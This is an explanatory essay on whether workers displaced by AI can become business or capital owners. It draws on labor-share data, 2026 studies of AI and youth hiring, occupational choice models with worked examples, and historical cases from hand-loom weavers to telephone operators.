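# Can workers displaced by AI become business owners and owners of capital?

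## What would it mean for a displaced worker to become an owner?

Technological displacement is the loss of jobs that follows when machines or software take over paid work. Most displaced workers look for another job, some retrain or retire, and a few go into business. According to one hopeful argument about automation, the technology that removes a job also makes it cheaper to start a company, so displaced workers can become owners. Generative AI (software such as ChatGPT, which writes text and computer code on request) has revived this argument. If one person with an AI subscription can do work that used to take an office full of people, perhaps a laid-off office worker no longer needs an employer.

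Whether displaced workers can become owners depends a lot on what "displaced" and "owner" mean. The official US definition of displaced workers, used in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. By that definition, 7.4 million workers were displaced in 2023–2025. These categories don't separate job losses caused by technology from other losses, so a worker whose department is cut after the firm buys an AI system is counted the same way as one whose department is cut after a merger.

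### Three kinds of ownership

The word "owner" can describe at least three quite different outcomes. A hypothetical insurance clerk, for example, earned $60,000 a year until her employer eliminated her job.

A displaced claims clerk might become self-employed, processing claims for a few small insurers and earning $55,000 a year after expenses. US statisticians would call hers a nonemployer business because it has no paid employees. She legally owns the business, but her income still comes from her own labor and would end soon after she stopped working. If AI pushes down the market price of claims processing, her rates will fall along with the salaries of the clerks who kept their jobs.

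Or she might own a firm that earns more than her labor is worth. Suppose the business grows to four employees and leaves $150,000 a year after she has paid everyone but herself. Hiring a manager to do her part would cost $80,000. The other $70,000 comes from owning the firm, with its customers, its reputation and its way of working. An economist would take off a bit more for the savings she tied up in it: $50,000 that could have earned 5% elsewhere costs her $2,500 a year. So the test is

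return to ownership = business income − market value of the owner's work − normal return on the owner's money.

If the clerk freelances without investing any savings and earns $55,000, she makes $5,000 less than her old salary of $60,000. But that job is gone. If the best job she can find now pays $45,000, freelancing leaves her $10,000 ahead. The result improves only because her alternatives have got worse, since the business earns the same amount in both comparisons. A rise in self-employment after layoffs can therefore reflect worse job options rather than more profitable businesses.

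Finally, she might own financial capital, such as shares, bonds, a flat she rents out, or a stake in a company someone else runs. She needs no business idea or customers for this, and she receives the income whether or not she works. But at a return of 4% a year, she would need $1.5 million to replace a $60,000 salary. A $20,000 severance payment invested at the same return would give her $800 a year. Wealthy households hold most shares because they had the money to buy them.

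One kind of ownership can lead to another, since a freelancer may hire people and a founder may sell the business and buy shares. But a count of new businesses combines freelancers with growing firms and leaves out shareholders.

### Why ownership matters if AI replaces labor

Most adults live mainly on what they can earn, so wages are a major way of distributing income across a country. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on how AI could change the value of human skill, Autor and Thompson consider two futures. In one, new kinds of valuable expertise keep appearing, and the main difficulty is moving people from old work to new. In the other, machines do expert work better and more cheaply, and human expertise loses its market value. Labor would then no longer be scarce, though other things still would be, and most adults would have little to sell. Autor and Thompson worry about the effects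 on both incomes and democratic stability.

People in such a world could live on what they own, or on government transfers funded by taxing owners. But if output increasingly goes to data center owners or their shareholders, the tax base can grow much more slowly than the economy (Fortune, 2026).

Freelancing offers very little protection against displacement by AI. If customers stop paying for human claims processing, freelance processors lose their work just as employees do. Owning a firm offers more protection if the firm's income depends on something other than its founder's skill. Financial capital offers the most, at least if it includes a stake in the AI that is replacing workers.

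Owning capital can matter to workers even if their labor keeps some of its value. Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that computers changed over about forty years. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, whose wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Scanners and tracking systems took over the more skilled tasks of inventory clerks. Far more people could then do the job, so employment rose 175% and wages fell 13%. An inventory clerk who kept the job throughout would not count as displaced, but could still have used another source of income.

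The labor share, the usual measure of how income splits between workers and owners, is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital. In the third quarter of 2026, employee compensation was 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is all income earned from production in the country, and in theory it equals gross domestic product. Employees are on course to receive less than half of that income in 2026, for the first time in any year since records began in 1929.

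A second official measure covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of the value of self-employed people's own work. By this measure, the labor share was 53.0% in the same quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This preliminary figure is the lowest in a series that starts in 1947.

A falling share is compatible with rising pay. The labor share is roughly

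pay per hour ÷ value of output per hour,

so it falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% and hourly compensation, after consumer price inflation, rose 1.0%. (The two figures use different price indexes, so the comparison is approximate.) Workers got a smaller slice of a larger total.

The 49.6% does not measure AI's effect. The decline has gone on for a long time, and economists disagree about how much of it is due to automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record income, as International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reported. Income outside wages also includes more than profit. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, points out that the national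 accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would get if they let their homes. Rental income grew 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, against 68% for wages and salaries, which ITIF blames on too little housebuilding.

When the insurance clerk goes freelance, her earnings move from "employee compensation" to business income in the national accounts. If a million clerks did the same, the 49.6% employee share would drop, even though they were all doing the same work for similar money. So a lower employee share could partly reflect more people working for themselves, which is ownership only in a very limited sense.

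### Who is losing work to AI

By late 2026, layoff figures showed surprisingly little effect from AI. The clearest changes were in hiring, and researchers disagree about how much AI contributed to them.

The most detailed US evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, a payroll company. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how far a language model could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group, which is a mild slowdown at most.

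Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

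The gap arose because employers hired fewer people, not because of layoffs. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose a job after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those barely exposed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. Young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the researchers' own checks, that gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well brings it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But education may be the route by which AI has its effect, since language models are good at the written-down knowledge that degrees teach. Adjusting for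 it could then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

The sample is also limited to full-time employees at firms that existed throughout the period, and few of those firms had under ten staff. Anyone who left to start a business drops out of the sample, which matters more for the question of ownership than for the study's own question.

The pattern is similar in France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the country's central bank, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Contract terminations fell too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

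The evidence that AI is reducing employment is weaker in Canada. A November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The agency's earlier *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew up to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Yet the Bank of Canada estimates that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people find it harder to get hired there. Separations stayed about equal between more and less exposed occupations. These findings are compatible, because hiring in exposed jobs may have slowed for several reasons and the Bank's comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

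Call centers look like a more straightforward case, since chatbots clearly can answer routine questions. Worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* by Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces. In its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was down from a year earlier only in the latest eight. But the Philippine outsourcing industry, which had about 1.9 million workers in 2025, was still growing, The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). A drop in headcount alone also does not show whether employers dismissed people or just stopped replacing those who left.

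Some people have lost jobs to AI. DG Trésor, the French treasury, says the first layoffs attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT, but that the total effect on employment cannot be determined yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers exposed to AI in California. If that pattern lasts, displaced workers may be better educated than the factory workers of earlier transitions, and possibly better placed to start a business.

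### The people who never got the job

The official definition of a displaced worker includes only people who have lost a job, so it excludes a 23-year-old who applies for fifty junior programming jobs and gets none. The 2026 evidence of harm is strongest for applicants like this, but they are mostly missing from the displaced-worker count and from studies of what people do after a layoff.

Recent graduates also have unusually little to start a business on. A claims manager laid off at 45 may have severance pay, some savings, and former clients who would take her call, and she knows which parts of the job go wrong. A graduate has an education, which is closer to what a language model already supplies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for that kind of codified knowledge but complements the tacit knowledge people pick up through practice. If they are right, entry-level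 jobs would have given future founders the tacit knowledge they could sell, and employers are filling those jobs less often.

### New owners and displaced workers

Autor and Thompson expect new kinds of expertise to keep emerging for some time, but they worry that the people who benefit are typically not those whose skills have just lost value. For example, displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

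A technology can create many new owners without any of them being workers it displaced. Suppose AI removes 1,000 clerical jobs in a city and 1,000 new firms open there in the same year. The founders might be the clerks, but they might equally be software engineers who quit good jobs, or people who already owned a company and opened a second one. The number of new firms is the same in each case, so only records that follow the clerks from the lost job to whatever they did next can show whether the clerks became owners.

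## Why might new technology turn workers into owners?

Starting a business usually means spending money before any customer pays, and hiring people for the work the founder can't do herself. Most employees never try it. According to the optimistic argument about AI, the technology removes enough of these costs to change their minds. The premises are roughly these:

1. New technology lowers the cost of starting and running a business.
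2. It makes experiments cheaper, so people can find out whether an idea works before they commit their savings.
3. It creates new products and new kinds of work, which leaves openings for new firms.
4. It replaces skills that a founder would otherwise have to hire, such as programming or bookkeeping.

If all this is true, more people will probably start businesses. Proponents often also expect workers who lose their jobs to AI to be among them, but the premises don't guarantee that.

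When prototypes cost less, more business ideas are worth testing. Suppose an idea has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $100,000 and is otherwise worthless, and the only way to find out is to build a prototype. The idea is worth $10,000 on average, so a $20,000 prototype isn't worth building, but a $1,000 prototype brings an average gain of $9,000. Nine out of ten tests still fail, though. Someone with a salary can keep trying in the evenings, while someone living on severance pay can afford only a few attempts.

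### Who makes the argument

*AI, Entrepreneurialism, and the Next Technological Ecosystem* (Stout and Fruits, 2025) compares AI with the transistor and the personal computer. In 1956 a settlement with the US Justice Department forced AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, to license its patents to anyone who paid reasonable royalties, and a cluster of new semiconductor firms followed. IBM later published the specifications of its personal computer, and thousands of companies built hardware and software for it. Stout and Fruits think AI is at a similar point, because a small team can now build in a weekend a prototype that once cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

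Both work for the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank. They use this history to argue against broad upfront regulation, such as the EU's requirements for AI models. The center does not disclose its donors. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, tax filings show that the center received $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021 and $100,000 from a technology trade association in 2022.

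*AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026), published by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, describes owners who use ChatGPT to write product descriptions, answer complaints and make sense of permit rules, tasks they might otherwise have paid someone to do. The company expects more small businesses to launch faster or survive longer, but not necessarily a wave of high-growth startups.

*Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT* (Wadman, 2026) estimates that at least 4 million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. The estimate is based on automated classification of messages from a random sample of more than 300,000 US users on consumer plans. This is good evidence that business owners use ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that it helps people become owners, since about 71% of these people were already running a business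 and might have managed without it.

OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (September 2026), a paper aimed at G20 ministers, notes that coding, analysis and design used to be available mostly inside organizations. To use them, most people had to join an organization, hire one, or raise the money to build one. The paper says AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, would give individuals direct access to these capabilities. It also acknowledges that established firms could capture most of the gains because they have advantages in data, distribution and capital.

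OpenAI sells the tools these founders would use, and business owners are good customers. Among ChatGPT users with a business or a business idea, active owners make up 67% of those on the free plan and 81% of those on Pro, a paid tier. In July, OpenAI announced an offer for small businesses in *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026). Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* had already proposed helping workers start AI-powered businesses with shared tools and financing. Salvaggio's *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026) called the proposal "a product pitch, not a policy" because it gave the government no stated role.

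LinkedIn's leaders address worried employees most directly. Ryan Roslansky, the chief executive, and Aneesh Raman, its chief economic opportunity officer, published the book *Open to Work* in March 2026. Raman told Webster, in *Why LinkedIn Believes AI Will Turn Workers Into Founders*, that becoming an entrepreneur used to take belief and resources that most people didn't think they had, and that AI now fills the gaps in their knowledge. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and sells AI tools, and Roslansky is also Microsoft's executive vice president in charge of Office, according to the company's post announcing the book, *Open to Work* (2026).

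In the same interview, Paul Cheek of MIT, whose research the book uses, pointed to LinkedIn as evidence, saying that "founder" is now one of the top job titles people add there. But anyone can add the title without having a customer, and a laid-off manager may well use it to avoid appearing unemployed. An AI company also earns its subscription fee whether or not the subscriber's business makes money, so the company's enthusiasm is poor evidence about founders' incomes.

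### Choosing between a job and a business

Economists usually analyze the decision to start a business with an occupational choice model, in which each person compares what a job would pay with what a business would earn and picks the better one. *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms* (Lucas, 1978) assumes that people differ in managerial talent, and that the more talented run firms while the others work for them. *A General Equilibrium Entrepreneurial Theory of Firm Formation Based on Risk Aversion* (Kihlstrom and Laffont, 1979) assumes instead that people differ in how much they dislike risk.

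*The Impact of Entrepreneurial Risk Aversion on Wages in General Equilibrium* (Feng and Rauch, 2015) explains the risk version. Anyone can take a job at a fixed wage or run a firm, which earns an uncertain amount after paying its workers. Each person has a wage at which the two options are equally appealing. Suppose a business would earn $60,000 on average. A cautious person might be just as happy with a guaranteed $40,000, while a bolder one would want $55,000. If jobs pay $50,000, the cautious person takes a job and the bolder one opens a firm. The wage adjusts until firms want as many workers as there are people who want jobs.

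Risk probably isn't the whole explanation. Newman (2007) showed that in a model of this kind, workers can be richer than entrepreneurs if entrepreneurs can insure themselves against part of their risk. Newman considers this result empirically implausible.

In either version, AI can create owners by making businesses pay better, which is what the optimists have in mind, or by making jobs pay less. Workers in Kihlstrom and Laffont's model receive a certain wage, so if AI makes real jobs less secure, some cautious people will switch to self-employment even though their businesses are no better than before.

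AI could also reduce the number of owners. If it mainly helps the best managers run much larger firms, some people who would have owned a small firm will work for a big one instead.

### The limit on a founder's money

So far, anyone with enough talent or nerve can start a firm. Evans and Jovanovic (1989), in *An Estimated Model of Entrepreneurial Choice under Liquidity Constraints*, extended Lucas's approach by adding the problem of paying for it. On average, a founder in their model ends the year with

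θk^α + r(z − k), where k ≤ λz.

Here k is the money she puts into the business, θ is her ability as an entrepreneur, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. Her own wealth is z, and r is one plus the interest rate, so r(z − k) is the money she kept back, plus interest, or, if negative, the debt she must repay. If she takes a job instead, she ends the year with w + rz, her wage plus her wealth with interest.

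The liquidity constraint, k ≤ λz, means that her investment k can be at most λ times her own wealth z. She can't borrow at all if λ is 1, and her wealth doesn't limit what she can invest if λ is infinite.

Using survey data on 1,443 white American men who were 24 to 34 years old in 1976, Evans and Jovanovic estimated that a founder could invest up to about 1.44 times his own assets (λ ≈ 1.44). A man with typical assets of $7,433 could therefore invest about $10,700. That covered the ideal investment of $8,603 for a founder whose ability was two standard deviations above average, but not the $16,739 for one at three standard deviations. The limit does the most harm to people with high ability and little money.

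Without the borrowing limit, an estimated 5.11% of the men would have become self-employed over two years instead of 3.81%, an increase of about a third. But almost 95% would still have stayed employees, because in the model their jobs paid better.

Evans and Jovanovic describe the estimates as only suggestive, and another version of their model implied a sixfold rise in entry, which they found implausible. Lee (2017), in *On the Relationship between Household Wealth and Entrepreneurship*, added credit borrowing to the model and found no relationship between wealth and starting a business. Evans and Jovanovic's model also does not fit displaced workers well, because it assumes there is no unemployment and the sample excludes men who were unemployed at the time of the survey. Programs that give unemployed people start-up money are a more direct test of whether money helps people start businesses.

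Fairlie and Krashinsky (2012), in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship Revisited*, worked out how losing a job affects the choice between finding another job and starting a business. A displaced worker has lost her seniority, and some of her skills were valued only by her old employer. Her next wage will therefore probably be lower, which makes starting a business more attractive. But she may also have to live on her savings and find it harder to get a loan.

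Suppose a displaced worker has $10,000 in savings and can invest up to 1.44 times that amount (λ = 1.44), or $14,400. If her business would ideally start with $30,000, she has to start it too small. If AI lowers the ideal amount to $12,000, she can start at full size. But if she first spends $4,000 of her savings while looking for work, her limit falls to $8,640, which is again too little.

### What a layoff does to the choice

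A hypothetical worker earns $60,000 and could run a business that brings in $52,000 a year before overhead. Overhead is $15,000 without AI and $5,000 with it. If her employer lays her off, the best job she can find pays $45,000. This example leaves out risk and any savings she would have to invest.

| Situation | Best job | Business | She chooses | Her income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, no AI | $60,000 | $37,000 | Job | $60,000 |
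| Employed, AI cuts overhead | $60,000 | $47,000 | Job | $60,000 |
| Laid off, no AI | $45,000 | $37,000 | New job | $45,000 |
| Laid off, AI cuts overhead | $45,000 | $47,000 | Business | $47,000 |

Suppose AI makes a worker's potential business $10,000 a year more profitable, but she would still be $13,000 a year better off in her job. She keeps the job and starts the business only after she is laid off. The statistics then include one more business, though its founder is worse off than before. A rise in new businesses therefore doesn't necessarily mean that founders have gained.

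Whether AI helped her in this example depends on why she lost her old job. Without AI she would have taken the $45,000 job, so the lower overhead leaves her $2,000 ahead. If she lost her old job in a merger, that $2,000 gain is AI's whole effect on her income. If her employer replaced her with AI, the technology also cost her $15,000, so she is $13,000 worse off overall.

If competition from other new firms cut her revenue by 5%, she would lose $2,600, more than the $2,000 she stood to gain, and the job would be the better choice. The job would also be the better choice if she had a modest dislike of risk.

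Lower costs alone would not have been enough for her to quit her old job, because even with no overhead the business would make only $52,000, less than her salary. For her to quit voluntarily, AI would have to increase the business's revenue by letting her serve more customers or sell something new.

### Pull and push

Economists say people are pulled into starting a business when the opportunities have improved, and pushed when their jobs have got worse or disappeared. They call the first group opportunity entrepreneurs and the second necessity entrepreneurs. The worker in the example fits both descriptions, since she lost her job and then found that a business was better than the jobs available. She is better classed as pushed, because she would not have started the business if her old job had still been open.

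Some proponents are clearly thinking of pull, where opportunity draws people into starting a business. In CBS News' *Want to start a business?*, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects experts in consulting, finance and legal services to break out on their own and compete with established firms. Unlike a laid-off claims clerk, these experts often have good salaries and clients who might follow them.

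Earlier research on US households found that the rate of starting a business was almost the same at every level of wealth, except among the very rich, where it was much higher. Fairlie and Krashinsky separated people who had lost a job from people who hadn't, and found that the rate generally rose with wealth in both groups. The overall pattern had looked flat because job losers, who start businesses at high rates and tend to have little wealth, raised the average rate among people with little wealth.

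The model can help distinguish whether AI is pulling people into business or pushing them into it. If AI is pulling them, more founders should quit jobs to start businesses, and they should expect to earn more than before. Founders who were pushed should start businesses after layoffs, and many should return to employment when better jobs turn up.

### What evidence the premises would need

Showing that AI has made businesses cheaper to start requires comparing the costs of similar businesses shortly before and after the tools arrived. Most commonly cited examples don't do this. Angela Lee, a professor at Columbia Business School, told CBS News about paying coders $20,000 for a website in the 1990s, and said a free AI tool can now build one in 20 minutes. But founders could use cheap website builders long before ChatGPT, so AI doesn't account for the whole saving. A website is also only a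 small part of the cost of starting some businesses, such as restaurants.

Cheaper experiments have to be judged by their results as well as their number. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) uses the release of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. After the release, people working alone found it easier to try out new ideas, while teams improved the quality of their products further. This supports the premise about experiments, but it is less encouraging for a displaced worker who has no team and needs an income.

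On new products, Stout and Fruits cite research by David Autor and others finding that nearly 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. But most people in new occupations have an employer, so this does not show that workers became owners. The ownership argument would need evidence that new firms, rather than old ones, supplied the new products, and that workers from declining occupations founded a fair number of those firms. Stout and Fruits say "the key question" is whether workers can move into new roles, including founding startups.

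The claim that AI replaces hired skills has better support. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after generative AI spread, new firms in places with a stronger AI presence had fewer shareholders, smaller executive teams and less experienced founders. J.P. Eggers, a professor at New York University, told Fortune (2026) that a one-year-old company had seven to nine people fifteen or twenty years ago, and that the number had already fallen to three or four by two or three years ago. Part of that decline came from the use of outside contractors, so small teams alone don't prove that AI is doing the work. To show that AI has replaced the missing staff, these firms would also have to sell as much as new firms did when they had more people.

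Unfortunately, displaced workers often have the same skills that founders no longer need to hire. In Wadman's data, marketing and copywriting is the most common use of ChatGPT among active business owners, at 26%. A laid-off copywriter who starts a business can use ChatGPT to help with her accounts, but the small businesses she hoped to write for can use it instead of hiring her. Slok expects the new firms to create jobs eventually, while Lee thinks founders who hire less will reduce the number of jobs overall.

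All four premises could be true without displaced workers being better off. To find out, researchers would have to compare founders' incomes with both their old pay and what similar displaced workers earn in new jobs. The worker in the example earns $13,000 less than she did before the layoff, but $2,000 more than similar workers earn in new jobs. Researchers would need both figures to see that the layoff hurt her and that the business was still her best option.

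## Who became owners when factories, farms and telephone exchanges were mechanized?

Several earlier waves of mechanization are a useful check on the optimistic argument because historians know how they turned out. Before the machines arrived, most of the weavers, craftsmen and farmers affected worked with their own tools or hoped to, so they could lose a business as well as a living. Telephone operators, by contrast, had always been employees.

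### Hand-loom weavers

In the late eighteenth century, British cotton weavers worked at home on wooden hand looms, which they usually owned or rented. Merchants, who were called manufacturers, supplied the yarn, collected the finished cloth and paid by the piece. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, describes the weavers as contract employees. Today they would probably be called freelancers with one main client.

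At first, new technology made hand weavers better off. In 1768 a weaver in Manchester earned about 70% of a building laborer's wage. Spinning machines then produced huge quantities of cheap yarn, which for decades only hand weavers could turn into cloth. From 1793 to 1817 weavers earned on average 93% more than they would have at the 1768 ratio, or about 35% more than a building laborer (0.70 × 1.93 ≈ 1.35). Then the power loom spread, and by the middle of the nineteenth century building laborers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers.

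| Year | Cotton cloth woven by power | Power looms in Britain | Hand-loom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1% | 2,400 | 208,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | 14,150 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

Weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, but their number fell by only about 5% between 1820 and 1832. Most kept running their own looms for less and less money, so a count of independent weavers in 1832 would have missed most of the damage done by the power loom.

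The cost of a mill kept weavers from buying power looms. A single loom cost £16.50 in Allen's figures, or 30 weeks' pay for a mill weaver on 11 shillings a week, and a good hand weaver could probably have saved that much during the boom. But the looms needed an engine to drive them, and the smallest steam engine that made economic sense drove 100 looms. A mill of that size cost about £4,530, or roughly 165 years of the same mill weaver's pay. The looms accounted for only 36% of that cost, and most of the rest went on the building and the engine.

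A single power loom at home would not have been much use to a hand weaver. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful design in 1802, and it averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, against 65 for a good hand weaver. Mill owners could still undercut hand weavers because they ran the looms for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, whom they paid less. They also had a separate machine to prepare the yarn, which let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms. These advantages came from owning a factory, so a man with one power loom in his cottage would not have had them.

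The required scale kept growing. The economist Bessen calculates that an American weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as one in 1802, but used seven or eight power looms instead of one hand loom.

The early mill owners mostly came from outside the trade. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, put about £30,000 into power looms but never built a profitable one. Engineers trying out new designs founded most of the few firms that followed. Because the mills mainly hired women, many displaced men didn't get the new jobs either.

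Hand weavers lasted longer where their labor was cheap. In the 1840s, Ulster's linen weavers still worked independently and by hand, because a man would do the work for about a shilling a day. Power looms took over only after the Famine had reduced the workforce and pushed up wages.

Allen uses totals rather than life histories, so his data don't show whether any weavers came to own mills. Some may have, but mills cost too much for there to have been many.

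### Craft shops and factories

At the start of the nineteenth century, almost all American manufacturing took place in artisan shops. *Mechanization Takes Command* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019) describes a proprietor, perhaps with an assistant or two, making goods entirely by hand with simple tools. *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor* (Katz and Margo, 2014) likens becoming the owner of such a shop to a farm laborer's progress toward running a farm. A worker who had learned the trade could hope to run either kind of small business.

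Factories divided the work into steps and gave many of them to operatives, who knew how to run a machine but not how to make the whole product. Operatives and unskilled workers rose from 58% of manufacturing workers in 1850 to 65% in 1910, while skilled artisans fell from 39% to 23%. White-collar staff rose from 3% to 12%, since large firms need people to manage them, keep their records and sell their products.

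If the owners' own labor is included, the share of manufacturing employment in shops with up to five workers fell from 24% in 1850 to 16% in 1880. The share in plants with more than 100 workers rose from 27% to 37%.

Steam was a big part of this because it raised output per worker more in large plants than in small ones, so a small shop gained less from buying an engine. Katz and Margo add that engines were costly and that larger firms may have been better able to pay for them out of past profits. A newcomer would then have faced a liquidity constraint like the one in Evans and Jovanovic's model, while competing with an established firm that was much less constrained.

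Powered machinery explains little of the loss of craft skill. In 1899 the US Department of Labor published a large comparison of how workers made the same products by hand and by machine. Using this data, *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2024) estimates that steam and water power accounted for only 7–15% of the fall in skill. Much of the rest probably came from dividing the work into simpler tasks, which requires enough orders to keep a team of specialists busy. If so, shoemakers could not have saved their shops just by acquiring steam engines.

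The supply of skilled managers also affected who became owners. In *Economic Development According to Chandler*, Engbom, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) extended Lucas's model of who runs firms to let owners hire professionals for administrative work, which allows firms to grow. They estimate that skills explain two-thirds of the shift in production to large firms as countries develop. A shortage of capable administrators had protected small owners from larger competitors, and education gradually removed that protection.

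What became of the artisans is less clear. Skilled manual workers made up 11.6% of the labor force across the whole economy in 1850 and 11.9% in 1910, partly because growing cities needed builders. So the crafts survived outside the factory, and some artisans found work inside it as mechanics who installed and repaired the machines. But these figures don't show what happened to individual artisans after their shops closed, because the skilled workers hired decades later were mostly different people.

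Carroll Wright, the US Commissioner of Labor, was already worried about machines displacing workers in 1886. *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2021) cites his report to Congress on the "temporary displacement of labor". The displacement was fairly described as temporary for the economy as a whole, but it may have lasted for individual workers, such as a fifty-year-old shoemaker.

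### Farms

Farming looks much more favorable to the small owner. One family could use a horse-drawn reaper, and later a tractor, on its own land, without needing many machines or a building to house them.

For a while the figures fit this picture. Katz and Margo estimate that farm laborers fell from 28.8% of the US labor force in 1850 to 16.8% in 1880, while farm operators (the people running farms) rose from 23.9% to 24.8%. Emancipation also contributed to this shift. The 1850 figure for laborers includes enslaved people, and many freed families later rented land or worked it for a share of the crop, so the census counted them as operators. By 1910 the operators' share had fallen too, to 16.6%.

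The number of farms kept growing for another generation, peaking at 6.8 million in 1935, then fell to 1.9 million by 2022, according to the US Census of Agriculture. Over the same period, the average farm grew from about 155 acres to 463.

The number of farms peaked in 1935 partly because of the Depression. Carter notes in *Labor*, her introduction to the labor chapter of *Historical Statistics of the United States*, that farming's share of employment stopped falling only in the 1930s, when farming took in people who couldn't find other work. So some of the farmers of 1935 were necessity entrepreneurs.

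A family with a tractor can work far more land than a family with horses. If total farmland is fixed and the average farm triples in size, two out of three farms must disappear. Farmers still owned the machines after mechanization, but there were far fewer farmers. Small owners could afford tractors, but tractors still reduced their number because land was scarce and their neighbors had tractors too.

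Many of the people who left farming in the nineteenth century were farmers' sons. In 1850, a young man who wanted to marry usually did best to wait to take over the family farm or business. Factory jobs grew by 600% between 1850 and 1900, and *Patriarchy, Power, and Pay* (Ruggles, 2015) describes young men leaving for jobs in factories, shops and offices that paid enough to support a family. For many families, then, the farm ended because the children had found work they preferred.

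Later departures from farming were probably less voluntary, but they seem to have led to wage work too. According to *A Time-Series Analysis of Self-employment in the United States* (Blau, 1987), the self-employed share of workers outside farming drifted downward until the early 1970s. It should have risen if former farmers had commonly opened shops or garages. Some surely did start businesses, but too few to offset the simultaneous decline in shopkeepers and tradesmen.

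How much capital departing farmers took with them depended on whether they owned their land. An owner could sell to a neighbor who had a tractor and leave with some capital, perhaps enough for a house in town. But tenants ran about 42% of farms in 1935, and a tenant had at most animals and equipment to sell. A landlord who bought a tractor could dismiss several tenants and keep the whole crop. Mechanization then raised the income from owning land, but the displaced tenants didn't share in it because they owned none.

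### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, telephone operator was among the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by hand at a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, the telephone company AT&T replaced them in over half of the US network with mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. The displaced operators are easier to trace than the weavers or the artisans, and the study of them is the best evidence from any of these transitions.

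Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, use a difference-in-differences comparison, which is possible because cities adopted dialing in different years. They take the change in young women's employment in a city that had just adopted dialing and subtract the change over the same years in cities that still used operators. A national slump would affect both groups, so the subtraction removes its effect. The method assumes that employment in the two groups of cities would otherwise have moved in parallel.

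Comparing cities isn't enough to show what happened to the women who were already operators, because someone who loses her job may move away or change occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore linked individual women's records from one census to the next. Many women changed their surname when they married, which normally prevents this kind of matching, so they used genealogical records to link them.

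Automation eliminated most telephone operator jobs. Women who reached working age afterward were still about as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been. Clerical and lower-skill service jobs, including some new kinds of work, grew enough to absorb them. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that existing operators were more likely a decade later to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

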